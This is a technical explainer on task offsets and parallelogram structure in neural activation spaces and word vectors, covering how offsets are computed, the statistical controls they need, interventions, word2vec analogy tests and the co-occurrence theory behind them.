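# Task offsets in neural activation space: directions that turn one sub-problem into another

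## How task averages and their differences are computed and read

A task offset is the difference between a neural network's average activity on one task and its average activity on another. Researchers compute offsets to learn how a network that performs many tasks organizes them internally. For example, a network might perform four tasks: reporting the shape or the color of an object, either while it is in view or after it has disappeared. Training might produce four unrelated patterns of activity, or each pattern might be a sum of parts shared between tasks, such as one part for "color" and another for "from memory". If the patterns are sums, the offset from "report the shape" to "report the color" is the same whether or not the object is in view. Researchers can test this by recording the network's activity and comparing the two offsets.

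Researchers have run this check on word vectors, visual reasoning networks, small recurrent networks, monkey and human brains, and large language models. Their results bear on three separate questions: whether the offsets are parallel, whether adding one to the network's activity changes what the network does, and how far the additive pattern extends beyond the few tasks in a figure. Parallel lines in a plot don't settle the second or third question.

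### Activity as a point in space

An artificial neural network consists of simple units. Each unit computes a number, its activity, from the activities of other units, weighted by connection strengths that training adjusts. An activation vector lists the activities of all the units in a layer, or in the whole network, at one moment. With 256 units, the vector has 256 entries and is a point in a 256-dimensional space.

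A recurrent network processes its input one time step at a time, and each activation vector depends on both the current input and the previous activation vector. This feedback lets the network retain information about a stimulus after it ends. When one recurrent network learns many tasks, a separate rule input usually specifies which one to perform.

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token an initial vector, and updates these vectors through a sequence of layers (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026, *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*). Within a layer, attention retrieves information from earlier tokens. Each token therefore has one activation vector per layer, and researchers have to choose which of these vectors to read. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, for example, reads the activity at the last token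 of the prompt and at the first two tokens of the answer.

### From many inputs to one offset

The procedure starts with many inputs for each task. For "report the color", these would be images with many colors, shapes and positions. The inputs for different tasks should differ only in the task. If the images for the color task contain more objects than those for the shape task, the offset will partly measure the difference in the number of objects.

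The task mean is the mean of the activation vectors over all inputs of one task. Early papers call it the task vector or task representation. Averaging removes much of what differs from input to input and keeps what the inputs share. The researcher also has to choose which time steps to include. Yang, Ganichev and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory*, averaged over inputs and over all the processing steps their network took. An average at a single moment, such as the end of the stimulus, gives a different point for the same task because it leaves out what the network does before and after.

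The term "task vector" also has another meaning. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) uses it for a network's weights after further training on a task minus its weights before that training, and *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, 2026) still defines the weight-space task vector this way. The weights stay the same from input to input, whereas a task mean is an average of the network's activity.

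The offset is one task mean minus another. The subtraction removes a large component, unrelated to any task, that activation vectors in language models tend to share. In *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then looked up the eight words each mean pointed to most strongly. Seven of the eight were the same for all three genres, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". After subtracting the model's average activation on general text, the fantasy mean pointed to "Elven" and "warrior", while the sports mean pointed to "clenched" and "pounding", which suggest a dramatic story as much as a match. Subtracting the mean of stories in general instead gave "scoreboard" and "spectators" for sports. What the offset isolates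 therefore depends on what is subtracted. A component common to both task means cancels out of their difference, but it can push the cosine between the raw means close to 1 and make every task look alike.

Task means in 256 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so papers usually plot them along their principal components. To find these, one first subtracts the average of all the points. The first component is the direction in which the points then vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. A plot of the first two components keeps as much of the variance as any two-dimensional projection can.

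Comparing two offsets requires both the cosine of the angle between them and their lengths. For offsets u and v, the cosine is u·v / (|u||v|), which equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Neuroscientists summarize such cosines in a parallelism score, as Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) did in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. The cosine does not measure length. The offsets (4, 0, 0) and (8, 0, 0) have a cosine of 1, but adding the first in place of the second covers only half the distance.

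### The parallelogram test

Suppose four tasks differ in two factors. Task A is the starting point, B changes one factor, C changes the other, and D changes both. The parallelogram test asks whether B − A equals D − C, that is, whether the change from A to B is also the change from C to D. If it is, the four task means form the corners of a parallelogram, and A, B and C suffice to predict D:

predicted D = C + (B − A)

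The error of this prediction is the true D minus the predicted one:

D − (C + B − A) = D − B − C + A

Statisticians call the right-hand side the interaction. It is the part of the fourth point that adding the offsets does not account for. It equals both (D − C) − (B − A), the difference between the two offsets for one factor, and (D − B) − (C − A), the difference between the two offsets for the other. If the test fails for one factor, it therefore fails by the same amount for the other.

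Several recent papers write the same condition in other notation. Under what Qin and colleagues call the parallelogram hypothesis, the activity for an entity with name n in role s is approximately a vector for the name plus a vector for the role. The name's vector cancels when one subtracts two roles of the same entity, so the offset between roles should not depend on who holds them. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, treat grids of any size. They split the mean for item i in class c (say, the word "walk" used as a verb) into four terms:

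M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the average of all the means, α(i) is what the item adds in every class, β(c) is what the class adds to every item, and γ(i, c) is the interaction. In a two-by-two grid, the four γ vectors are identical up to sign, and each is a quarter as long as D − B − C + A.

### A worked example with four tasks

The following example uses invented numbers and takes its task names from a recurrent network trained on 20 cognitive tasks. In Go, the network responds in the direction of a stimulus, and in Anti, in the opposite direction. The delayed versions add a waiting period, so the network must remember where the stimulus was. Three units are enough to cover the general case, because four points span at most three dimensions, however many units a network has.

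| Task | Task mean, small interaction | Task mean, large interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Go (A) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Delayed Go (B) | (4, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 5) |
| Anti (C) | (0, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 5) |
| Delayed Anti (D) | (4, 4, 0) | (4, 4, 0) |

With the small interaction, the delay offset is (4, 0, 1) for Go and (4, 0, −1) for Anti. Their dot product is 15 and each has length √17, so the cosine is 15/17, about 0.88. The prediction for Delayed Anti is (0, 4, 1) + (4, 0, 1) = (4, 4, 2). The true point is (4, 4, 0), so the error (true minus predicted) is (0, 0, −2), which equals D − B − C + A. The error is almost half as long as the offset, even though the cosine between the two offsets is high.

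The squared deviations from the average add up to 16 along the first unit, 16 along the second and 1 along the third, and the three directions do not covary. The first two principal components, which the plot shows, therefore hold 32/33 of the variance, about 97%, and the four tasks form a perfect square on them with sides of 4. The plot leaves out the third component, which contains the whole interaction, so the tasks look exactly additive even though the prediction is off by 2.

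Replacing both 1s by 5 gives the right-hand column. The delay offsets become (4, 0, 5) and (4, 0, −5), their cosine falls to −9/41, about −0.22, and the prediction misses by 10. The third direction now accounts for 25/57 of the variance, against 16/57 for each of the two factors, so the interaction has become the first principal component. Plotted against the delay direction, it still yields a tidy rectangle, 5 by 4. But the labels are in the wrong corners: Delayed Go is now diagonally opposite Go, where Delayed Anti belongs. Plotted against the Go-to-Anti direction, it yields another rectangle, with Anti opposite Go. (The two factors tie for second place here, so software may return any mixture of them as the second component. An even mixture puts Delayed Go and Anti on the same spot.)

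When the interaction is at right angles to a factor, as it is here, the cosine between that factor's two offsets equals the factor's variance minus the interaction's, divided by their sum. This gives (16 − 1)/(16 + 1) for one cosine and (16 − 25)/(16 + 25) for the other. The cosine turns negative once the interaction's variance exceeds the factor's.

Papers use "the cosine" to mean different things. Xu uses it to compare the combined change D − A with the sum of the separate changes, (B − A) + (C − A). This measure is considerably more lenient, giving 0.94 and 0.49 on the numbers in the table, where the cosine between offsets gives 0.88 and −0.22.

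The right-hand column is also the left-hand column with the third unit multiplied by 5, so a single unit on a larger scale can decide the outcome. This happens in practice because transformers contain a few "rogue" dimensions with very large means and variances. Houghton and colleagues divide every dimension by its standard deviation before they compute anything. This is reasonable, but it changes the cosines too, so readers need to know whether a paper does it.

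### What to compare the numbers with

Cosines and prediction errors therefore have to be computed in the full space, before any projection. Beating a random baseline is little evidence that a cosine is large, because two random directions in 256 dimensions have a cosine of about 0, give or take 0.06, and almost any structure exceeds that.

Offsets can look parallel merely because two groups of points lie far apart. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) makes this point about countries and capitals. If all the countries occupy one region and all the capitals another, every arrow from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, including the arrow from France to Beijing. Increasing the delay factor in the task example from 4 to 20, while keeping the small interaction, shows the same effect. The cosine between the correct delay offsets rises to 0.995,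 but the wrong pairing, Go to Delayed Anti and Anti to Delayed Go, now has a cosine of 0.92. Most of the agreement therefore comes from the large distance between the delayed tasks and the others.

The remedy is to shuffle the labels and recompute everything. Fournier and colleagues keep the first word of each pair, permute the second words, and measure how often two correct offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones. The score is 0.5 if the correct pairing is no better than a shuffled one and 1 if the correct offsets are always more parallel.

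Shuffling the task labels is less informative with only four tasks. Which task is diagonally opposite Go determines the whole parallelogram, so there are only three arrangements to compare. In the example with the small interaction, the correct arrangement misses by 2 and the other two by 8 each. With the large interaction, the correct arrangement misses by 10 while the other two still miss by 8, so the correct one does worse than both. If the points were random, the correct arrangement would have the smallest miss one time in three, so a single parallelogram cannot be strong statistical evidence by itself. Strong evidence requires more tasks, or the same result in many separately trained networks.

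Shuffling matters even more when researchers have searched for a favorable view of the data. *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing* describes such a search in recordings from the lateral prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in working memory. The researchers found a subspace (a smaller set of directions) in which the code for a remembered location stayed the same across two delay periods. When they shuffled the locations in the second delay relative to the first and repeated the search, the resulting subspace contained little information, and the code in it still changed. Without that control, the original result might only have shown that a flexible enough search can find a stable code in any data.

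By contrast, noise makes task averages look less additive than they are. Suppose a network has 256 units, each with a variance of 1 between inputs, and a researcher averages over 256 independent inputs per task. Even if the true interaction is zero, errors in the four means will produce an estimated interaction with a typical length of 2, the same as the miss in the worked example. Houghton and colleagues deal with this by splitting the inputs in half, estimating the interaction separately in each half, and taking the dot product of the two estimates. The noise then cancels on average, leaving only what the two halves share.

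Even a clean measurement may not give an interaction of exactly zero. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial language whose rules combined word and class purely by addition. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, still developed an interaction. Its median share was only 0.0056 in the widest networks, but it was statistically distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Linear networks cannot produce an interaction from additive inputs. A detectable interaction therefore need not come from the tasks, and its size relative to the factors matters more than whether it is statistically significant.

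### Three strengths of evidence

Parallel offsets are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. They show where the task means lie, but not whether the rest of the network uses the shared direction. That direction might only reflect a difference between the inputs.

An intervention gives stronger evidence, because the researcher changes the network's input or activity and observes the output. Qin and colleagues recorded language models' activations on two prompts that placed the same name in different roles, for instance in a family tree, and subtracted one activation from the other to get an offset between the roles. They then took a new prompt with other names, added the offset to one person's activation and subtracted it from another's. The models then answered questions as if the two people had exchanged roles. An offset estimated from one name therefore worked on others, which is hard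 to explain if the models did not use that direction.

A successful intervention does not show that the geometry is exactly additive, so geometry and behavior need separate measurements. Adding Go's delay offset to the mean for Anti gives (4, 4, 2), but the mean for Delayed Anti is (4, 4, 0). The network will still perform Delayed Anti flawlessly if its output units ignore the third unit, but the same error could ruin the response if they depend heavily on that unit. Xu found something like the harmless case in language models given a persona and a task. The interaction vector could be long, yet replacing the true activity with the additive prediction barely changed the next few words.

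The most demanding test is to fix the vectors for the parts, the layer and the scaling first, and then predict combinations that influenced none of those choices. C + (B − A) predicts D without including it in the calculation, but a researcher who looks through dozens of tasks and publishes the four that make the best square has used D to choose the square.

Large grids make this test much harder to pass by luck. A two-by-two grid has four means, and an additive description needs three vectors to produce them, which leaves one independent vector to test the description. The artificial language of Houghton and colleagues combines 60 word forms with 4 classes, which gives 240 means. If these were additive, 63 vectors would be enough to produce them, which leaves 177 independent vectors for the test.

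A less strict version of the test uses a classifier. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of training a linear classifier to tell red triangles from red circles, then testing it on blue ones. For the four tasks, the equivalent is to draw a boundary halfway between Go and Delayed Go, perpendicular to the line joining them, and use it to sort Anti from Delayed Anti. Both land on the correct side with the small interaction, even though the additive prediction misses by 2, but both land on the wrong side with the large one. A classifier can sort a left-out combination correctly without placing it accurately, so a high score supports a shared direction but doesn't show how close the four points come to a parallelogram.

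## Word vectors: what the king and queen analogy shows

Psychologists used the parallelogram to explain analogies forty years before it became a popular test of word vectors. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) represented animals as points in a space where animals that people judged similar lie close together. Its three dimensions correspond roughly to size, ferocity and humanness. To solve "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", the model adds the offset from rat to pig to the position of goat. The result is an "ideal solution point", where there is usually no animal. The model predicts that when people choose from a list, they will pick an animal less often the farther it lies from this point.

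People had judged only how alike the animals were, yet the offsets in this space also captured relations between the animals. Word vectors likewise have offsets that capture relations nobody built in.

### How word2vec learns from text

The word2vec program, which Google researchers released in 2013, builds its space from text instead of human judgments. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two versions. One averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle. The other, called skip-gram, takes one word and predicts its neighbors.

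Skip-gram gives every word two vectors, one for when it is the given word (v) and one for when it is a neighbor (u). Suppose "crown" occurs near "king" in the text. Training then adjusts the numbers so that the dot product of v for "king" and u for "crown" goes up. Comparing "crown" with every other word in the vocabulary would take up to ten million calculations at each step, so the program draws a few random words instead, perhaps "gearbox", and pushes their dot products with "king" down. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, call this negative sampling. For each pair of neighbors, training increases

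log σ(u·v) + Σ log σ(−uᵢ·v)

where the uᵢ belong to the random words and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. After millions or billions of words of text, the program keeps the v vectors and discards the rest.

Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, but this alone doesn't explain why differences between vectors line up. Later theoretical work traced that alignment to the statistics of which words occur together.

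Like a task mean, a word vector summarizes many examples, in this case every occurrence of the word in the training text. The vector is the same in every sentence, so it needs no further averaging, but it mixes all of the word's senses, so the vector for "queen" partly reflects mentions of the rock band.

### The analogy test

The king and queen example comes from an earlier 2013 paper by Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig, who used vectors from a recurrent network. They found that king − man + woman gives a point whose closest word is "queen". In January 2013, Mikolov and colleagues built a large test of such analogies, with 8,869 semantic questions, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", and 10,675 syntactic ones, such as "mouse is to mice as dollar is to what?". They wrote lists of word pairs by hand and combined the pairs into questions, so the questions are far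 from independent. For example, the 506 questions about common capitals come from only 23 pairs (23 × 22 = 506).

For a question "A is to B as C is to what?", the scoring rule is

answer = the word x, other than A, B and C, with the highest cos(x, C + B − A)

Only an exact match with the expected word D counts as correct, so synonyms count as errors. The best skip-gram model, with 1,000-dimensional vectors and 6 billion words of training text, answered 65.6% of the questions correctly. When both were trained on the same smaller body of text, skip-gram answered 55% of the semantic questions correctly and a recurrent network 9%. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one raised the best models' accuracy by about 10 percentage points. One would expect this if each pair's offset combines a shared direction with a substantial part specific to that pair.

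The October paper extended the test to phrases. Its 3,218 questions include "Montreal is to Montreal Canadiens as Toronto is to what?" (the answer is the Toronto Maple Leafs). The best model, trained on about 33 billion words, answered 72% correctly. Mikolov and colleagues also plotted countries and their capitals on the first two principal components of their 1,000-dimensional vectors. The countries lie on one side and the capitals on the other, and the lines joining each country to its capital are roughly parallel. The plot made a strong impression because no one had taught the model what a capital is.

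The test only looks up the word nearest to the vector sum, and no network processes that sum, so neither the test nor the plot is an intervention.

### What the exclusion of question words hides

Leaving out A, B and C, as a person solving the analogy would, greatly affects the result. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, applied the rule to skip-gram vectors without this exclusion. The nearest word was C in 93% of cases and B in another 5%, so the answer to king − man + woman would typically be "king".

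With the exclusion, a question can come out right even if the offset contributes nothing. Take "banana is to bananas as dollar is to what?". If the sum lands anywhere near "dollar", the rule discards "dollar" and returns the next closest word, which is probably "dollars". Linzen measured how often this happens with baselines that use only part of the question:

- Returning the nearest neighbor of C, without looking at A or B, answered 70% of the plural questions correctly.
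- Moving in the wrong direction, to C − (B − A), still answered 45% of them.
- Over the whole test, the nearest neighbor of C was right about 24% of the time and the word closest to B + C about 31%, compared with 60% for the full rule.

So the offset contributes, but by very different amounts for different relations. Ranking models by accuracy can also mislead. Of three sets of vectors that Linzen compared, the one with the lowest accuracy (53%) beat the baselines by the most, and so offered the most evidence of consistent offsets.

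Linzen also reversed the questions, going from Greece to Athens instead of from Athens to Greece. This flips the sign of both offsets but leaves the angle between them unchanged, so a pure test of parallelism would give the same score. Accuracy fell from 90% to 53% on common capitals and from 69% to 17% on American cities and their states. The drop on cities and states is less surprising, because a state has many cities and only one counts as correct.

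Why does the sum stay so close to C? Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, suggest that the offset is usually too small to reach another word. Fournier and colleagues disagree: they found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The trouble is the angle. For word vectors of length 1, their analysis implies that the sum lies closer to D than to C only if

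(B − A)·(D − C) > 1 − cos(C, D)

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of D − C, so if the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must exceed 0.5. The average cosines that Fournier and colleagues measured in word2vec range from 0.03 for lexical relations, such as synonyms, to 0.30 for inflection. These averages are too low to bring the result closer to D than to C.

The analogy fails when the input words are allowed as answers, so the word vectors do not form nearly perfect parallelograms. The word pairs may still share a weaker direction, but finding one requires a different measurement.

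### Which relations have parallel offsets

The 2013 test consists mostly of easy relations. Rogers and colleagues used a harder set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, giving 98,000 questions. They tested GloVe, a set of word vectors fitted to counts of how often words occur near each other. Fournier and colleagues used the same relations to measure the offsets in word2vec directly. For each relation, they computed the average cosine between its offsets, for both correct and shuffled pairs. They also computed the score described earlier, which they call pairing consistency and which is 0.5 at chance level.

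| Relation type | GloVe accuracy, question words excluded | GloVe accuracy, question words allowed | word2vec cosine, correct pairs | word2vec cosine, shuffled pairs | word2vec pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (student, students) | 59.5% | 10.5% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Encyclopedic (Athens, Greece) | 26.3% | 10.8% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexical (sofa, couch) | 10.2% | 2.1% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |
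| Derivation (bake, baker) | 8.2% | 0.3% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |

Inflectional relations score well on every measure. Lexical relations (synonyms, antonyms, parts and wholes) have almost no common direction. This makes sense at least for synonyms, since it is hard to see what single direction would lead both from "sofa" to "couch" and from "car" to "auto".

The encyclopedic relations, which include the geographic ones, are the interesting case. Their accuracy is three times that of derivation, but their pairing consistency is lower. The correct offsets have an average cosine of 0.198, and shuffling the pairs only reduces it to 0.170. Combining the start words of one encyclopedic relation with the end words of another even raised it to 0.260. Most of the apparent parallelism therefore comes from groups of words that lie in different regions, and the country and capital plot could look much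 the same for that reason alone. (Capitals are only one of the ten relations in this average, so they may do better than the group.)

Rogers and colleagues show how much accuracy depends on plain closeness. When the cosine between C and D was below 0.1, GloVe answered 1.3% of questions correctly. Between 0.8 and 0.9, it answered 85.5%. Expanding the score explains this. Before normalization, the match between the sum and the right answer is

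(C + B − A)·D = C·D + (B − A)·(D − C) + (B − A)·C

Only the middle term depends on whether the offsets are parallel. Fournier and colleagues found that the first term, the similarity of C and D, is on average the largest.

Even when a relation looks regular, its offset can vary from one word pair to another. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using the offsets of ten different verb pairs. The offset from "apply" to "reapply" gave the right answer. "Acquire" and "reacquire" gave "fiancée", "tell" and "retell" gave "betrothed", and most of the others gave "marries" or "marrying".

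Word vectors can contain a relation even when adding a single vector doesn't recover it. Rogers and colleagues also tested a method that trains a classifier on many examples of the target class (say, words for women) and then looks for the word nearest to C that belongs to that class. Its overall accuracy was 44%, compared with 26% for the offset rule, and allowing the question words as answers made no real difference.

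The direct measure also changes which word vectors rank highest. Numberbatch, which draws on a database of general knowledge, had the highest pairing consistency for all four types, with 0.924 for inflection. On the standard analogy test of inflection, it scored only 36%, while word2vec scored 69%. The analogy score is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether offsets are parallel.

### Do people complete parallelograms?

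Rumelhart and Abrahamson meant their model as an account of human reasoning, and word vectors made it possible to test it on a much larger vocabulary. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, asked 486 people to complete analogies such as "answer is to riddle as key is to what?". They collected about 30 answers to each of 858 questions and tested how well simple rules predicted those answers. Each rule ranked the more than two million words in the vocabulary, and it did well if people's answers were near the top.

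A rule that ignores A and B and ranks words only by their similarity to C matched human answers slightly better than the parallelogram rule. Leaving out ties, it ranked 54% of human answers higher than the parallelogram rule did with word2vec, and 57% with GloVe. The two rules did about equally well on the most popular answer to each question. The overall result is still awkward for a theory of analogy, because the similarity rule doesn't use the relation between A and B.

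People in a hurry might just name a related word, so Peterson and colleagues also had people rate, from 1 to 7, how similar the relations in two word pairs were. The cosine between offsets predicted these ratings well for some relations, such as worker and tool (farmer and tractor), but failed for pairs of similar or contrasting words.

Two further experiments pose a deeper problem because it doesn't depend on which word vectors one uses. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, but people's ratings of how similar two relations are can change with the order. People who saw "angry: smile" before "exhausted: run" rated the similarity 4.76 on average, compared with 2.36 for the opposite order. Of 500 comparisons, 75 differed significantly between the two orders, while about 25 would be expected by chance.

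The other experiment used chains of pairs. "Nurse: patient" is like "mother: baby", and "mother: baby" is like "frog: tadpole", but "nurse: patient" is not much like "frog: tadpole". If relations were fixed points and similarity depended on the distance between them, two points close to a third could not be very far from each other. Peterson and colleagues converted similarity ratings to distances by assuming that similarity falls exponentially with distance, and found significant violations of this constraint in 9 of 12 such chains. The likely reason is that "mother: baby" involves two relations, caring and parenthood, and the pair it is compared with determines which one people think of. A single offset can't represent that shift, although vectors that change with context might.

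Six years later, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (March 2026) defended the model in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*. Thomas Griffiths is an author of both papers. The new argument is that people may be bad at producing analogies but good at recognizing them, in which case the answers they produce are the wrong data for testing the theory.

Liu and colleagues gave 846 of the earlier questions to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and collected 40 answers per question from each. Then 390 people rated the human and machine answers to a large subset of the questions. They slightly preferred the answers of five of the six models, with the largest gap being 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The gap came from the unusual answers that people sometimes give. When the comparison included only the most common answers from each side,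 no model did significantly better than people, and two did worse.

The evidence for the parallelogram is that raters tended to prefer the models' answers when those answers had offsets more parallel to B − A, as measured in GloVe, than the human answers did (a standardized coefficient of about 0.2). Greater similarity to C did not increase the models' advantage and, if anything, went with a smaller one. The coefficient for parallelism was about as large when the analysis included only the most common answers.

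Liu and colleagues also adjusted GloVe so that known analogies would form better parallelograms, after removing the word pairs that occurred in the test. With the adjusted vectors, the top-ranked word matched a person's answer 9.8% of the time, up from 4.8%. The correlation between the parallelogram rule's predictions and the ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24.

Unlike the earlier results, these show that the parallelogram rule carries information about which analogies people consider good that similarity to C does not explain. But a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variance in ratings, even after training the vectors for the purpose. The similarity rule also still had the better average rank, for both people and language models. Liu and colleagues point out that a few badly missed answers dominate this average, and that the parallelogram rule does better near the top of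 the list. That is a fair objection to the measure, but it limits the theory's success to the most predictable answers.

When Liu and colleagues measured parallelism in the internal activity of four of the language models, it predicted the ratings much less well than parallelism in GloVe did (coefficients of 0.03 to 0.09, compared with 0.19). So despite the paper's title, the support does not come from the geometry of language models. They also did not repeat the experiments on order and on chains of pairs, so the objection that one fixed offset cannot represent a pair with several relations still stands.

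## Why word co-occurrence counts produce parallelograms

Word2vec's training objective adjusts only dot products and has no term for the differences, or offsets, between word vectors. If the offsets still line up, the cause must be how often words occur together in the text.

### From counts to dot products

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

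PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

P(i, j) is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of neighboring words consists of i and j, and P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of the two words. If each word makes up one in 10,000 words of a text, we would expect them to form one pair in 100 million by chance. If they actually form one pair in a million, their PMI is log 100, or about 4.6. A PMI of zero means the words co-occur at chance level.

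In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that skip-gram's dot products tend toward these values. Suppose "crown" occurs near "king" a times in the text, and the program also draws it b times as a random word for "king". Training makes σ(u·v) an estimate of the probability that a pair came from the text. The best estimate is a/(a + b), which requires u·v = log(a/b). If the program draws k random words per real neighbor, b is k times the number of co-occurrences expected by chance, so

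u·v = PMI − log k

The PMI values form a table with a row for each word and a column for each context word. Word2vec approximately factorizes this table, meaning that it finds a short vector for each row and each column such that their dot products roughly reproduce the entries. GloVe factorizes the logarithms of the raw counts, but it also has an adjustable number for each word that can absorb the word's log frequency. Subtracting the two words' log frequencies from the log count gives their PMI, up to a constant.

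Word vectors with a few hundred dimensions can't exactly reproduce a PMI table with tens of thousands of columns, so training gives up accuracy on rare pairs to fit the frequent ones better. Pairs that never co-occur have a PMI of minus infinity, which no dot product can match. In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) compared word2vec with a linear projection of the PMI table and found an average correlation of 0.64 for the 10,000 most frequent words in a small Wikipedia corpus. Theories that assume an exact factorization therefore describe an idealized word2vec.

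### When two offsets match

In this idealized setting, the condition for a parallelogram is simple. Going from "king" to "queen" must change the probability of every context word w by the same factor as going from "man" to "woman":

log [p(w | queen) / p(w | king)] = log [p(w | woman) / p(w | man)]

The word "she" might be five times as likely near "queen" as near "king", and five times as likely near "woman" as near "man". "Throne" is far more common near the royal words, but this doesn't affect the parallelogram as long as "throne" is about equally common near "king" and "queen", and about equally rare near "man" and "woman". "Bee" distorts the parallelogram because it occurs near "queen" much more than near "king", with no such difference between "woman" and "man".

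Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) conjectured this condition when they introduced GloVe, and *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved it for exact factorizations. The left-hand side equals PMI(queen, w) − PMI(king, w), because the frequency of w cancels. It is therefore the dot product of the offset from "king" to "queen" with the context vector of w. If both sides agree for every w, the difference between the two offsets, which is the interaction, has a dot product of zero with every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, the interaction must then be zero. The argument also works in reverse, so the condition is necessary and sufficient.

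Offsets can be parallel under a weaker condition. In *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, Ri, Lee and Verma (2023) built a simpler model that pulls co-occurring words together and pushes other words apart, and compared differences between probabilities instead of ratios. If p(w | a) − p(w | b) is the same multiple ζ of p(w | c) − p(w | d) for every w, the two offsets are parallel, but one is ζ times as long as the other. Only ζ = 1 gives a parallelogram. Ri and colleagues found 984 analogies in the Bigger Analogy Test Set that nearly met the condition for parallel offsets. In 774 of them, ζ differed from 1 by more than 5%, so even when the probabilities imply a common direction, the offsets usually differ in length.

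### Two explanations of the condition

Checking the ratio condition means comparing tens of thousands of context words for each analogy. The main theorem of Ethayarajh and colleagues replaces them with a few numbers. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI as

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

which equals log [p(x | y) p(y | x)] and so measures how well each word predicts the other. Under their assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as csPMI rises. A parallelogram has opposite sides of equal length, so king–queen must have the same csPMI as man–woman, and king–man the same as queen–woman. The theorem says that a set of word pairs forms an exact analogy if and only if these equalities hold and the four words of any two pairs lie in one plane.

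The "only if" part follows, but the "if" part doesn't quite. Put "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 1), "man" at (3, 1) and "woman" at (4, 0). The four points lie in a plane and both equalities hold, with distances of √2 and √10. But the offsets from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. The theorem needs a further condition to rule out such crossed shapes. (The ratio condition has no such gap, since it compares the offsets themselves.)

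The theorem also assumes that the factorization is exact, that every word is equally likely to occur near itself, and that the context vectors are scaled copies of the word vectors. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, point out that the two sets of vectors can't be equal for typical texts, because a table of dot products within a single set of vectors has properties that real PMI tables lack. The same problem remains if one set is a scaled copy of the other.

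csPMI does somewhat better as an approximation. Ethayarajh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between negative csPMI and squared distance across random word pairs from Wikipedia. Across 14 types of analogy, accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more from pair to pair (a correlation of −0.70). This is partly due to one relation, countries and their currencies, which had the highest variance and an accuracy of only 9%. Without it, the correlation in their data weakens to −0.57. The typical country and currency occurred together only 19 times, so that relation may fail just because its counts are noisy. The theorem does not explain why pairs that people consider analogous should have the same csPMI.

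Allen and Hospedales try to answer that question by starting from meaning. They say that one set of words paraphrases another if the same context words occur around both. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", the passages that contain both "king" and "woman" should have the same surroundings as those that contain both "man" and "queen". They then derive, for every context word c,

PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + paraphrase error + dependence errors

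The paraphrase error is log [p(c | queen, man) / p(c | king, woman)]. The dependence errors measure how much more or less often than chance the two words in each set occur together, both overall and in the presence of c. There is no need to assume that word and context vectors are equal, and the log k terms cancel. The step from PMI to word vectors only requires that the factorization roughly preserve sums.

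This equation holds for any four words, so it explains parallelograms only if the errors are small. Fournier and Dunbar measured them on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word sets that the theory needs, such as "king" with "woman", occurred together within a window of five words. Word2vec trained on the same text with the same window still reached its usual accuracy. Where they could compute the errors, the dependence errors were at least three times as large as the paraphrase error in every relation. The paraphrase error was not small either, since the correct word set typically ranked in the millions among 100 million candidates.

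Fournier and Dunbar had to replace infinite logarithms with a large finite number, which inflates the errors. A larger corpus would make more of the terms measurable. The errors add up to the interaction between the four rows of the PMI table, and this interaction depends only on how often pairs of words occur together. Splitting that total into paraphrase and dependence requires counts of three words occurring together, which word2vec never uses, however large the corpus. The paraphrase account correctly describes the interaction but probably doesn't explain why it is small.

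### Words as bundles of attributes

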